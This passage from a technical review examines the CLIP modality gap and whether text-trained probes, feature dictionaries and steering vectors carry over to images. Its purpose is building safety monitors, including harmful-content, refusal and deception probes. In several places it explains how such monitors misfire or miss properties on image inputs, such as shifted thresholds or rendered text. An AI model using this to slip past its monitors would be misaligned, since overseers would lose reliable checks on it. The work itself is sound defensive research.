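$$\frac{\max_j a_{ij}-a_{ii}}{\tau}.$$

This is zero if the right caption ranks first and can be very large if it doesn't. In a batch of two captions where the wrong one leads by 0.05 in similarity, the loss at $\tau=0.01$ is about 5. If the encoders can't correct the ranking, they can still reduce the loss by making all the similarities more alike. Shrinking the lead to 0.005 reduces the loss to about 1. Packing all the captions into a tight cluster at some distance from the images has this effect, and researchers observe this pattern as the modality gap.

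On this account, the gap depends on mistakes that the encoders can't avoid. Liang and colleagues had found something similar in a simulation with six image-text pairs on a sphere, two of them mismatched. At low temperature, closing the gap raised the loss, but this effect disappeared when they removed the mismatches. The account may also explain why Fahim and colleagues got such a small offset, since their encoders learned to match every pair correctly.

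### Captions that leave things out

In real data, many of these unavoidable mistakes probably come from captions. A photograph shows the breed of a dog, the weather and the colour of the towels, while its caption may just be "a dog on a beach". The image encoder can't predict which details the caption will mention, and the caption fits many other photographs too. Schrodi and colleagues argue that this information imbalance limits how similar the embeddings of matched pairs can become. Training can then reduce the loss further only by pushing mismatched pairs apart. Each of those pairs consists of an image and a caption, so this also pushes the two modalities apart.

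Schrodi and colleagues tested this with pictures of handwritten digits that varied in thickness, swelling, fractures, size and colour. Each caption named the digit and one to five of these attributes. The more attributes the captions named, the smaller the gap became, and with all five it closed even when it had been large at the start. They then trained CLIP models on 12 million web images with full captions, with half of each caption removed, or with three quarters removed. The full captions gave the smallest gap.

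When captions are vague, a model should be less certain of its matches, either through a higher temperature or through different embeddings. In another experiment, Schrodi and colleagues took a model trained on full captions and trained it further on captions cut to a quarter. The gap grew much more when the temperature was frozen than when the model could adjust it, but the model's uncertainty reached a similar level in both cases. They therefore suggest that the gap may be a useful feature as well as a defect.

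Most of the embedding's dimensions have nearly the same mean for images and for text. The gap lies in a few dimensions with very different means, and two of these are enough to separate the modalities perfectly.

Yi and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for the gap. They prove that if the embeddings of each modality form a cone that extends in every dimension, the contrastive loss brings the cones together wherever they started. But a gap remains if image and text embeddings are confined to two different subspaces. In the case they analyse, where each subspace has one dimension fewer than the full space, the angle between the mean image and text embeddings shrinks only to the smallest angle that the subspaces allow. CLIP's embeddings do fall into partly different subspaces, but the theorem assumes this confinement and doesn't explain why it happens.

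This analysis is evidence against starting cones as the root cause of the gap. It fits Fahim and colleagues' finding that CLIP's embeddings use only part of the available space, but not their view that the loss inherently favours a gap. Mager and colleagues support the view that the loss creates the gap, but only at low temperatures and with imperfect encoders. They agree with Yi and colleagues that ideal encoders would have no gap. Together, the experiments suggest that most of the gap comes from a low temperature and from pairs that the encoders can't reliably match. They also suggest that incomplete captions make such pairs common and that the starting cones affect the gap's final size.

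### Attempts to close the gap

The simplest correction subtracts part of the gap vector from every image embedding and adds it to every text embedding. Researchers usually judge the result by zero-shot classification, in which CLIP labels an image by comparing it with a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog". Liang and colleagues tried a range of shifts on five tasks. The best shift for each task improved accuracy by 0.1 to 2.4 percentage points, but on three of the five it made the gap larger.

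Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, explain why closing the gap this way can hurt. Let $\mathbf{g}$ be the gap vector, $\mathbf{t}_c$ the text embedding for class $c$, and $\alpha$ the strength of the correction. Before rescaling, the corrected similarity is

$$(\mathbf{x}-\alpha\mathbf{g})\cdot(\mathbf{t}_c+\alpha\mathbf{g})=\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{t}_c+\alpha\,\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{g}-\alpha\,\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{t}_c-\alpha^2\|\mathbf{g}\|^2.$$

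For a given image, the terms $\alpha\,\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{g}$ and $\alpha^2\|\mathbf{g}\|^2$ are the same for every class and don't affect the ranking. The term $-\alpha\,\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{t}_c$ differs between classes, so the correction gives some classes an advantage regardless of the image. As Sato and colleagues increased $\alpha$ on ten image collections, the gap shrank steadily, while average accuracy rose and then fell. At $\alpha=0.5$, which would make the two means coincide without rescaling, predictions were concentrated on a few classes. These were mostly the classes that the formula favours, and the average rank correlation between a class's advantage and the number of images assigned to it was 0.74.

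Dropping the dimensions that separate the modalities can do even more damage, because these dimensions also strongly affect similarity. Schrodi and colleagues give an example with four-dimensional vectors. An image has a similarity of 0.995 with the right caption and 0.975 with a wrong one. Without the first dimension, the similarities are 0.822 and 0.917, so the wrong caption becomes the closer match.

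Yi and colleagues compared both corrections with their own, which keeps only the directions that images and text share. The table gives the angle between the means, followed by zero-shot accuracy.

| Correction | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7°, 89.0% | 74.2°, 65.2% | 71.0°, 63.3% |
| Shifting the means | 7.0°, 81.0% | 30.5°, 54.5% | 51.7°, 60.4% |
| Dropping dimensions | 72.5°, 14.9% | 73.2°, 6.4% | 69.7°, 49.5% |
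| Keeping shared directions | 5.4°, 86.4% | 30.4°, 64.5% | 50.4°, 62.5% |

Keeping the shared directions reduced the gap most and cost little accuracy, but unmodified CLIP was still the most accurate on all three collections.

Changing the training loss works better than correcting a finished model. Fahim and colleagues added loss terms that pull matched pairs together and spread the embeddings more evenly, then fine-tuned CLIP on COCO with 128-dimensional embeddings. The gap fell from 0.66 to 0.08. Retrieval was slightly worse or about the same, and zero-shot accuracy rose a little on average. The score on a test of arithmetic across modalities also rose, from 36.0 to 42.2. This test adds the difference between two text embeddings to an image embedding, then looks for a picture that shows the change.

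Mager and colleagues tried a smaller change, swapping the image and caption embeddings of some pairs in each batch. The loss then also compared some images with images and some captions with captions, so pushing the modalities apart no longer helped lower it. They fine-tuned CLIP on COCO separately with this loss, with Fahim and colleagues' added terms, and with the standard loss at two temperatures.

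| Loss | Gap | Classifier telling image from text | Right caption ranked first | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, temperature starting at 0.01 | 0.88 | 100% | 75.8% | 51.9% |
| Standard, temperature raised to 0.70 | 0.02 | 50% | 49.7% | 15.5% |
| Fahim and colleagues' added terms | 0.12 | 80% | 76.3% | 43.6% |
| 1% of pairs swapped | 0.12 | 74% | 75.8% | 54.0% |
| 50% of pairs swapped | 0.05 | 54% | 75.2% | 46.3% |

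Swapping 1% of pairs removed most of the gap, left retrieval unchanged and improved zero-shot accuracy. Swapping half of them closed the gap further but lowered zero-shot accuracy. Fahim and colleagues' terms lowered ImageNet accuracy by 8 points here, although they had raised it slightly in the original experiment. The baseline may explain the difference, because Fahim and colleagues had replaced CLIP's last layer with a randomly initialized one and started from an ImageNet accuracy of only 13%.

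The high temperature closed the gap almost completely and ruined both retrieval and zero-shot accuracy. Yet it was by far the best setting for linear probes that detect the kinds of object in an image. Their average precision was 70%, compared with 18% at the low temperature. *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) describes this as a general trade-off in which low temperatures help a model tell individual items apart and higher ones favour clusters of items with similar meanings. Mager and colleagues trained and tested each probe within one modality, so their result shows that the embeddings contain clearer categories but doesn't show that a probe would transfer from text to images.

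*One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) concludes that the gap's effects and the appropriate remedy vary by task. The results above support this. An overseer who wants to search images with text may do best to leave CLIP unchanged, while one applying a text-based tool to image embeddings has more reason to reduce the gap.

### Larger models and larger datasets

There is little evidence on whether the gap shrinks with scale, as one might hope if image and text representations converge, and the results are mixed.

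Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero (2026) made the most controlled comparison in *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*. They trained 30 CLIP models on the same 12 million image-text pairs, combining each of five image encoders with each of six text encoders. The models ranged from 13 to 497 million parameters. The gap between image and text embeddings shrank fairly steadily as either encoder grew, but widened slightly when the two largest image encoders were paired with the largest text encoders.

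As the text encoder grew, the average distance between pictures and their captions increased, especially for small image encoders, so a smaller gap didn't mean that matched pairs lay closer together. Larger encoders also tended to spread their embeddings more evenly over the sphere. This alone can bring the image and text means closer, because the mean of evenly spread embeddings lies near the sphere's centre. Part of the shrinkage in the gap may therefore have little to do with how well images and text match.

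Schrodi and colleagues report the opposite trend in models trained on unfiltered web data of increasing size. Measured on COCO, the gap was:

| Largest possible number of training pairs | Gap |
|---|---|
| 12.8 million | 0.733 |
| 128 million | 0.773 |
| 1.28 billion | 0.898 |
| 12.8 billion | 0.875 |

Filtering the data reduced the gap at every size. In the smallest collection it fell from 0.733 to between 0.346 and 0.519, depending on the filter. In the largest, the two filters tested reduced it only from 0.875 to 0.849 and 0.862. This is consistent with poorly matched captions widening the gap, but filtering also makes a collection smaller, and smaller collections had smaller gaps even before filtering.

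Differences in embedding length may explain some of the conflict. Char and colleagues fixed the length at 512 numbers, whereas larger CLIP models often have longer embeddings. When Fahim and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with the standard loss, the gap grew from 0.10 with 32 numbers to 0.31 with 64 and 0.66 with 128.

Schrodi and colleagues found that, across 98 existing contrastive models, a larger gap correlated with slightly better performance. They attribute this to other differences between the models, such as size. When they compared only models trained on the same dataset, a smaller gap correlated with better performance in most cases, but few of these correlations were statistically significant. These results don't support a prediction that the gap will close as contrastive models grow.

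Some writers use "modality gap" for a different quantity. *TokenSwap* (2026) uses it for the difference in multimodal language models' accuracy between text-only questions and questions that mix text and images. Training with ten times more compute reduced that difference by only 2.8%. This result does not measure the distance between CLIP's image and text embeddings.

### Matching patterns in separate places

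The gap is compatible with the claim that image and text representations converge, because that claim is about which items are close to which others within each modality. Adding the same vector to every caption embedding leaves the distances between captions unchanged, so two sets of embeddings could have the same internal distances and still lie far apart. Yi and colleagues analyze such a case. They assume that the similarities among images exactly equal those among the matching captions, which is the kind of agreement Huh and colleagues predict, and a gap still remains if the two modalities occupy different subspaces.

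Schrodi and colleagues tested whether CLIP's image and text embeddings have the same relative structure. For each class in several datasets, they averaged the image embeddings and the text embeddings separately, then compared how the two modalities ordered the class's neighbours. Their measure is 0 for identical orders and 1 for reversed ones, and unrelated orders would score about 0.5. CLIP scored 0.34 on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 but about 0.5 on datasets with 100 classes.

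Taken at face value, this is almost no agreement, which is hard to reconcile with the neighbour scores of about 0.3, far above chance, that Herbst and colleagues found for CLIP. But those scores count only the ten closest items, while the ordering of 100 classes depends mostly on comparisons between distant ones, such as whether a teapot is closer to a lorry or to a lizard. CLIP's image and text embeddings may agree on close neighbours and little else. If so, shifting the means can't make them match, however small the gap becomes.

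A contrastive model can have high retrieval accuracy even if its image and text embeddings don't match, because retrieval only requires an image to be more similar to its own caption than to other captions. In CLIP, two unrelated captions are typically more similar to each other than a caption is to its own image. A text search through a collection of images and captions would therefore tend to rank irrelevant captions above the right image, even if the same search worked perfectly on images alone.

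Image and text embeddings are interchangeable only if every tool gives the same result for either one. A linear classifier that can always tell them apart is a counterexample. A probe for harmful content might also fail on images, because its threshold depends on the average position of text embeddings. Subtracting each modality's mean can correct a constant offset like this, and researchers have used such re-centring in refusal monitors, but it can't restore details that a caption never contained.

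## What a probe, feature dictionary or steering vector needs in order to transfer

A tool built on text uses directions in a language model's representation space, and often the positions of the vectors too. Whether it works on images depends on how the image vectors relate to the text vectors. Each tool requires a different kind of match between them, because a probe reads a property from a vector, a feature dictionary decomposes the vector, and a steering vector changes it.

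### Moving a probe from text to images

In the simplest case, one invertible matrix $M$ turns the vector of every text into the vector of the matching image, so that $h_{\text{img}}=Mh_{\text{text}}$. The score of a text probe with weights $w$ is then

$$w^\top h_{\text{text}}=w^\top M^{-1}h_{\text{img}}=(M^{-\top}w)^\top h_{\text{img}},$$

where $M^{-\top}$ is the inverse of $M$, transposed. A probe with weights $M^{-\top}w$ therefore gives each image exactly the score that the original probe gives the matching text. The researcher needs to know $M$ but doesn't need any labelled images.

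If $M$ is a rotation $R$, its inverse equals its transpose, so the new weights are $Rw$. The cat detector from the earlier example has weights (1, 0), and the 90-degree rotation turns them into (0, 1). The new detector gives 1 for pictures of cats, at (0, 1), and 0 for pictures of cars, at (−1, 0).

Multiplying a probe's weights by $M$ is correct when $M$ is a rotation, but not when it stretches the space. Suppose $M$ multiplies the first coordinate by ten and leaves the second unchanged. Weights of (1, 1) must then become (0.1, 1), so that a text at (1, 0) and its matching image at (10, 0) both score 1. Multiplying the weights by $M$ would instead give (10, 1), and the image would score 100. As Murphy and Brostow explain, directions that read from a representation change by $M^{-\top}$ when the representation changes by $M$, and only their dot product stays the same.

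No exact $M$ relates real image and text spaces, and they often have different numbers of dimensions. It is usually easier to fit a map $P$ from image vectors to text vectors and leave the probe unchanged. If the map leaves an error $e$, so that $h_{\text{text}}=Ph_{\text{img}}+e$, the image's score is off by $w^\top e$. A map with a small average error can still be useless for a particular probe if most of the error lies along $w$.

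In a vision-language model, visual tokens and word tokens share one residual stream, so a researcher can apply a text probe to the visual tokens without any map. Doing so assumes that $M$ is the identity.

### Correcting a constant offset

Suppose the directions do match, but every image vector equals the matching text vector plus a fixed offset $g=(0.8,\,0)$. A text probe has weights $w=(2,\,1)$ and a threshold of 0, and its scores average −1 for benign texts and +1 for harmful ones. On images, every score rises by

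$$w^\top g=2\times 0.8+1\times 0=1.6.$$

Benign images now average 0.6 and harmful ones 2.6, so the probe flags the average benign image. Every score rose by the same amount, so the ranking is unchanged. A test that only measures how often a harmful image outscores a benign one would not reveal this problem, even though a monitor using the old threshold would raise frequent false alarms.

Subtracting the offset from the image vectors lets the probe work on them. *TextME* (2026), a method for running text-trained components on other kinds of input, estimates the offset as the difference between the average embeddings of the two modalities. This estimate is easy to obtain because it doesn't require matched pairs of samples.

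The texts and images do need a similar mix of content, however. Suppose half the texts in the sample are harmful but only 1% of the images are. The average text then scores 0 and the average image 0.62. Subtracting this difference from the image scores moves benign images to −0.02, almost onto the threshold, because part of the difference came from the share of harmful material in each sample rather than from the modality.

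A probe needs no correction if its weights are perpendicular to the offset, since $w^\top g$ is then zero. Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language*, proved that training can produce such weights. Their result assumes that the offset is the same for every image-caption pair, that it is perpendicular to the directions in which embeddings vary, and that the embeddings average zero in those directions. A linear function fitted to image embeddings with squared error and a penalty on large weights then has the same loss on captions as on images. Weights along the offset don't help distinguish images, so the penalty removes them. Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, show that minimising the contrastive loss can produce a constant, perpendicular offset under certain conditions.

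The assumption of a constant gap between image and text embeddings holds fairly well in CLIP for categories and less well for individual items. On COCO, Zhang and colleagues compared the direction from caption to image with the average direction. The mean cosine similarity was 0.94 when they first averaged the embeddings within each class, and 0.70 for single pairs.

They then trained classifiers on CLIP's image embeddings to detect 80 kinds of object and tested them on captions. The table gives F1 scores, which account for both false alarms and misses, averaged over the 80 kinds.

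| Classifier | Means subtracted | F1 on images | F1 on captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | No | 67.9 | 54.3 |
| Linear | Yes | 67.8 | 61.7 |
| Small neural network | No | 71.6 | 61.4 |
| Small neural network | Yes | 71.3 | 63.6 |

Centring recovered about half of the performance that the linear classifier lost when it was transferred from images to text. Some of the remaining loss is probably unavoidable, because captions rarely name every object in a picture. An overseer with a text probe needs to transfer it from text to images, which Zhang and colleagues report is also possible.

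Centring aligns the means of image and text embeddings but leaves other differences between them in place. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Geometry of Compromise* that centring reduced the distance between CLIP's mean image and text embeddings by 97%, from 0.686 to 0.020. Yet matching images and captions still had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.3, and captions generated from the embeddings did not improve. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) likewise finds that image and text embeddings can have the same mean but quite different distributions.

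One such difference is how widely the scores vary. If image scores vary half as much as text scores, the averages for harmless and harmful images after centring are −0.5 and +0.5. A threshold of 0 still works, but a threshold of 0.8, chosen on text to limit false alarms, would miss the average harmful image. *Text-Only Training for Image Captioning with Retrieval Augmentation and Modality Gap Correction* (2025) corrects for differences in spread by matching the standard deviation of each dimension as well as its mean.

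### A similarity of 0.99 with one property missing

No correction to the mean or the spread can help if the image vectors don't contain the property at all, and a high similarity score can't rule this out. Take an image space and a text space with 100 dimensions each, all independent and with equal variance. Let 99 of the dimensions be identical in the two spaces and the last one unrelated. In a large sample,

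$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{99}{\sqrt{100}\,\sqrt{100}}=0.99.$$

A probe that reads any of the 99 shared dimensions transfers perfectly. A probe that reads the remaining text dimension gives random scores on images, and no rotation or other map can improve them, because the image representation doesn't contain that information. The earlier pair of models with a CKA of 0.99 differed along a direction of low variance, which has little effect on CKA. Here CKA gives every dimension equal weight, but the score is still high because only one dimension in a hundred differs.

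*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* makes this averaging precise. Let $X$ hold the centred image vectors, one per row, and $Y$ the centred caption vectors. A task is a list $z$ with one label per item. The paper considers the weights $X^\top z$ for images and $Y^\top z$ for captions, up to a constant. If $z$ is +1 for harmful items and −1 for an equal number of benign ones, these weights point from the benign average to the harmful average, which is also how researchers construct the refusal direction. Linear CKA turns out to be the average agreement between the two readouts, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

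$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\langle XX^\top z,\;YY^\top z\rangle}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|XX^\top z\|^2\;\mathbb{E}\,\|YY^\top z\|^2}}.$$

The average is over tasks in which the labels of different items are uncorrelated, as if someone had labelled each item by tossing a coin. Safety labels are correlated. For example, two photographs of rifles nearly always get the same label. An overseer also cares about a few specific properties.

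The paper also shows that the agreement on the best and worst possible tasks equals the largest and smallest eigenvalues of $\tfrac12(K_XK_Y+K_YK_X)$, where $K_X$ and $K_Y$ are rescaled versions of the kernels $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$. In the 100-dimensional example, with the shared dimensions scaled to 1, these eigenvalues are 1 and 0. Predicting labels that follow the missing dimension is one task with zero agreement.

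As described earlier, the Procrustes distance limits how much readouts can differ, but this limit is also an average over tasks. A large distance doesn't imply that the readouts differ much, since they may agree well on average when two representations differ slightly in many dimensions. A more useful check would compute $z^\top K_XK_Yz$, the agreement between readouts for one list of labels $z$, which the paper suggests for comparisons that start from a specific hypothesis. An overseer could do this with a modest set of captioned images labelled for the property in question, and would need the labels only to test the probe, not to train it.

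Real image and text spaces are much less alike than the two in this example. Herbst and colleagues found that most of their agreement lies in relatively few dimensions. A probe for a broad category is likely to rely mainly on those shared dimensions, while a probe for a subtle property may rely mainly on the others.

### Reconstruction and labels in a feature dictionary

For a sparse autoencoder trained on text to work on images, a few of its dictionary entries must add up to something close to each image vector, and each entry must still represent what its label describes.

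Average reconstruction error can be as misleading as CKA. Suppose image vectors vary equally along 100 dimensions, one of which text never uses. A text dictionary could reconstruct 99% of the variance without having an entry for that dimension. If that dimension distinguishes a photograph of a real injury from one of stage make-up, the dictionary can't reveal the difference.

How much reconstruction matters depends on what an overseer wants to claim. To detect biological toxins, an overseer may need only one entry that responds reliably to pictures of them, even if the dictionary reconstructs the rest of each picture badly. But claiming that the model represents nothing dangerous in a picture requires nearly complete reconstruction, because the dictionary could miss the dangerous part.

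Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the labels are correct for images, either. An annotator might label an entry "toxins" after reading texts about poisons. If those texts also described laboratories, the entry might respond to every picture of glassware and still help reconstruct those pictures accurately. Someone has to look at the images that activate the entry most strongly before trusting its label.

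When image and text vectors lie in different spaces, the researcher also has to move the dictionary. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, worked out how to do this between two language models. They write the autoencoder as

$$z=\sigma(Wh+b),\qquad h\approx Dz+c,$$

where $\sigma$ sets small or negative values to zero. One map takes vectors of the new model into the old space, $h\mapsto P_\downarrow h+b_\downarrow$, and another takes them back, $h\mapsto P_\uparrow h+b_\uparrow$. Mapping a vector into the old space, applying the autoencoder there and mapping the result back is the same as using a new autoencoder with

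$$W'=WP_\downarrow,\quad b'=Wb_\downarrow+b,\quad D'=P_\uparrow D,\quad c'=P_\uparrow c+b_\uparrow.$$

Each row of $W$ works like a probe that determines whether an entry is active, and each column of $D$ is the direction that entry adds. An uncorrected offset $g$ shifts the inputs to $\sigma$ by $Wg$, a different amount for each entry. Some entries could then be active on every image and others on none, which is more confusing than a single shifted threshold.

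A feature dictionary can lose much of its accuracy even when moved between closely related models. Chen and colleagues tested pairs of models from the same family, with the same training data and tokenizer. When they moved a dictionary from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B, the unexplained share of the variance rose from 0.21 to 0.42, partly because the smaller model's vectors have fewer dimensions, so the dictionary covers only part of the larger model's space. Moved dictionaries were more useful as a starting point for further training, which in a smaller pair of models reached high reconstruction quality with 30–50% less computation than training from scratch.

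Entries for sentence structure, such as one that is active on the last comma of a list, mostly transferred well, but entries for meaning, such as food or animals, tended to transfer either very well or hardly at all. This matters for images, where an overseer needs the entries for meaning and those for sentence structure have no obvious use.

### Position and effect in steering vectors

A steering vector $v$ is a change to a representation, so under the map $M$ it becomes $Mv$, while the weights of a probe become $M^{-\top}w$. The two rules agree only for rotations. If $v$ is the difference between two averages, as the refusal direction is, a constant offset cancels out:

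$$(M\mu_1+g)-(M\mu_2+g)=M(\mu_1-\mu_2).$$

Steering therefore avoids the problem that put the benign images above the probe's threshold, but it requires the direction to have the same effect on what the model does. For a small change $\delta$ to a layer, the score of output $t$ changes by roughly $u_t^\top\delta$, where $u_t$ is the direction that raises this score fastest. Suppose the first coordinate of an image model's layer records whether a picture shows a weapon, but the output depends only on the second coordinate, so $u_t=(0,\,1)$. A probe can read the first coordinate perfectly, but adding $(1,\,0)$ to the layer does not change the output.

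Murphy and Brostow found that real models can match in how they position items without matching in which directions affect their outputs. The image models DINOv2 and DINOv3 match language models fairly well in which items lie close together. But with a linear classifier attached to give them class outputs, the directions that raise their class scores matched language models less well than those of a baseline with random layers, with neighbour scores of 0.140 and 0.174. This match also got worse as the DINO models grew. Much of the evidence for convergence comes from DINOv2, so it gives little indication of whether steering vectors will transfer.

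The vision-language model Qwen3-VL showed the opposite pattern. Its vectors for image patches did not detectably match a language model's vectors before anyone fitted a map, but the directions that influence its answers did match. Steering vectors from text might therefore work on a model that scores low on the usual similarity measures.

A steering vector needs a suitable strength as well as the correct direction. Adding a vector of length 1 changes a representation of length 5 substantially but one of length 500 negligibly, so Murphy and Brostow scaled each step in proportion to the typical representation length in the receiving model. Even with scaling, a transferred vector may lose some of its effect. Rotated vectors transferred between language models and image classifiers trained without text had 20–23% of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors. Chen and colleagues found that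 vectors for switching the language of a response transferred well between two language models for some languages and poorly for others, with better results for more common languages.

### Where the map comes from

For images and text, the obvious source of a map is captioned images. From their vectors in the two models, a researcher chooses the $P$ that minimises

$$\sum_i\|h_{\text{text},i}-Ph_{\text{img},i}\|^2.$$

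The pairs don't need safety labels, so they are much easier to collect than training data for an image probe, but they determine what the map preserves. The best $P$ predicts the average caption vector for a given image vector, so it drops whatever the captions leave out. If the captions read "a man holding a gun" and omit the orange tip that marks a toy, the map will tend to discard the tip even when the image model represents it clearly. More captions of the same kind won't help, but a smaller set that includes the tip might.

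A general linear map from 1,024 to 4,096 dimensions has about 4.2 million adjustable weights. A rotation has fewer and can't stretch or shrink anything, so it can be fitted with fewer paired examples if the two models' geometries match. Murphy and Brostow used fewer than 600 class names to fit each rotation between a language model and an image classifier, and the rotations achieved 84–85% of the steering effect of the best linear map.

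They also offer a partial explanation of why a rotation might be enough. Many models rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each layer reads it. Adjusting the next layer can then compensate for rotating the stream or scaling it uniformly, but not for stretching a single axis. The angles between directions are therefore a real property of each model. Two separately trained models may still have different angles, and Murphy and Brostow can only conjecture that learning about the same world makes them similar.

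A researcher with very few image-text pairs can use anchors, which are items that exist in both modalities, instead of fitting a map. The researcher replaces each vector with a list of its similarities to the anchors, such as 0.8 to "knife", 0.1 to "bicycle" and 0.3 to "kitchen". Two spaces that differ only by a rotation give identical lists, so a probe trained on the lists for texts also works on the lists for images. The choice of anchors matters because the probe cannot detect a property that changes none of the listed similarities.

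Some researchers dispense with pairs altogether. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, start from a table of similarities between image classes and another between the class descriptions, without knowing which image class belongs to which description. They look for the matching $\pi$ that makes the tables most alike:

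$$\min_\pi\sum_{i,j}l\big(X_{ij},\,Y_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}\big),$$

where $X$ and $Y$ are now the two tables and $l$ measures how much two entries differ. Ten classes allow about 3.6 million matchings, and 30 allow more than $10^{32}$. The general problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently, and a leading commercial solver failed on problems with fewer than 30 classes.

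Schnaus and colleagues developed a better approximate solver and tested 33 image models and 27 language models on four datasets. They found many correct matches, enough to build a simple image classifier without any image-text pairs. But accuracy varied greatly with the choice of classes, so they also searched for sets of classes that were likely to match well. An overseer can't choose categories by how well they match. Similar classes are especially hard to tell apart, because if real guns and replicas are almost equally similar to everything else, swapping them barely changes the tables. The method also averages many images into one vector per class, which removes differences within the class. Koepke and colleagues point out that such results come from restricted settings with around 100 classes, and argue that they don't scale to real image and text data.

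Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, translate individual embeddings rather than class averages, but only between text models. Their method, vec2vec, trains a translator against a second network that is trained to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones. Other loss terms train the translator to recover the original vector after translating it there and back, and to preserve distances between items. They trained each translator on about a million unpaired embeddings from each model. Training was unstable, so they ran it several times and kept the best result.

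On questions and answers like those in its training data, vec2vec usually placed a translated embedding closest to the right one among about 8,000. On medical records the results were often much worse. The share of correct matches fell from 95% to 8% for one pair of models and from 84% to 1% for another. The models in each pair had the same modality and similar training objectives, as Jha and colleagues' hypothesis assumes, but an image model and a language model have neither in common. Unpaired matching depends on the overall shape of the data, and rare, specialised content has little influence on that shape. Captioned images are plentiful, so overseers have little reason to accept the limits of unpaired matching for images. The method would be more valuable for inputs that few people have described in words.

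### Which safety properties images and text share

Even a perfect map can carry only properties that both modalities represent. Visible weapons are the easiest case, because captions tend to mention them, image models recognise them, and agreement between the modalities is strongest for broad categories. CLIP's image embeddings also group concepts by category. In *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Nguyen, Ding and colleagues (2026) found that only about 3% of outside concepts were as close to a category as its own least typical members, compared with 33% when they shuffled the category tree. Text embeddings acquire a similar structure during training, because one caption calls a dog a "labrador" and another just a "dog", which draws the word "dog" towards the average of all dog pictures. A text probe for weapons could therefore extend to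 pictures of rifles and knives, at least in contrastive models. Detecting a weapon in a picture does not establish that a request is harmful, however, since the same rifle might hang in a museum.

A small spatial detail is much less likely to transfer. In a photograph of a gas valve, for example, the angle of the handle shows whether the valve is open. Language models can represent "the valve is open", but the handle covers few pixels, an image encoder may not preserve its angle, and few captions would mention it. Zhang and colleagues list texture and object orientation among the attributes that are hard to diagnose through language for this reason. Vectors for individual patches may retain more detail than a single vector for the whole image, but a map fitted on ordinary captions would still have had little chance to learn where that detail is encoded.

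Text rendered in an image presents a different difficulty, because the model has to read it. A screenshot of a request for bomb-making instructions contains the same words as the typed request, but a model trained only on photographs may represent it as dark marks on a white page, close to a screenshot of a recipe. A vision-language model that can transcribe the request must represent its wording somewhere, though perhaps only after several layers. A text probe could therefore fail on the visual tokens as they enter the language model but succeed at a later layer.

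The case for convergence rests on what images and text both depict, and neither depicts a model's intent to deceive. An image encoder trained on its own therefore has no such intent for a probe to detect. If a vision-language model represents this intent, it probably does so in the layers that produce its answer, whether the question arrived as text or as an image. A deception probe trained on text conversations might work on those layers when the input includes an image, as long as the image doesn't shift the representations the probe uses. Its success would not be evidence of convergence, because it would come from layers that one model uses for both text and images.

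## Interpretability tools carried from text to images

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, found that a feature dictionary trained on text could respond to pictures. They fitted sparse autoencoders to a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest dictionary had 34 million entries, and its training data contained no images. They describe entries for cities, people and chemical elements that respond to pictures of the thing as well as to its name in many languages.

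These examples show that a text dictionary can work on images, but not how often it does. Anthropic hasn't published Claude's weights, so outsiders can't trace how a picture activates an entry. Open models allow closer tests, and the results are more mixed.

### Visual tokens in a text dictionary

Venhoff and colleagues looked for where in a language model a text dictionary starts to fit visual tokens. Their model uses a linear map to connect CLIP's image encoder to a frozen Gemma-2-2b-it. At each layer, they ran the visual tokens through that layer's Gemma Scope dictionary, measured how well it reconstructed them, and counted the active entries. A word activates only a tiny share of the dictionary, so if a visual token activates far more, its reconstruction probably combines entries that don't really fit.

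To check the labels, the researchers first removed entries that were active on more than 5% of the images or more than 0.5% of the original text, because such entries are hard to interpret. They then took the three most active remaining entries for each of 1,000 images and asked GPT-4o whether any of the three labels strongly matched something in the image. For comparison, they gave Gemma the same information in words.

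In the early layers, the dictionary reconstructed the visual tokens badly, too many entries were active, and the labels seldom matched the picture. All three measures converged with those for text at around layer 18 of 26. This pattern makes sense because Venhoff and colleagues trained the linear map to help Gemma produce the right answer, and nothing in that training required visual tokens to resemble words when they entered the model.

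Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, repeated the test with more models. In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, the visual tokens again fit the text dictionary in late layers. But in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they didn't fit it at any layer, and few of the labels matched. Model size can't explain this difference, because the Llama model is between the two Gemma models in size. The dictionaries might explain part of it, since the Gemma models were tested with Gemma Scope and the Llama model with Llama Scope.

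An overseer therefore can't assume that a published text dictionary will work on a model's visual tokens, even at a late layer.

### Training the projector to fit the dictionary

Kravets and colleagues' own method, VISTA, forces the fit. They freeze the image encoder, the language model and the dictionaries, and train only the projector, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}+\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{\ell\in M}\big\|\mathrm{SAE}_\ell(e^\ell)-e^\ell\big\|_2^2.$$

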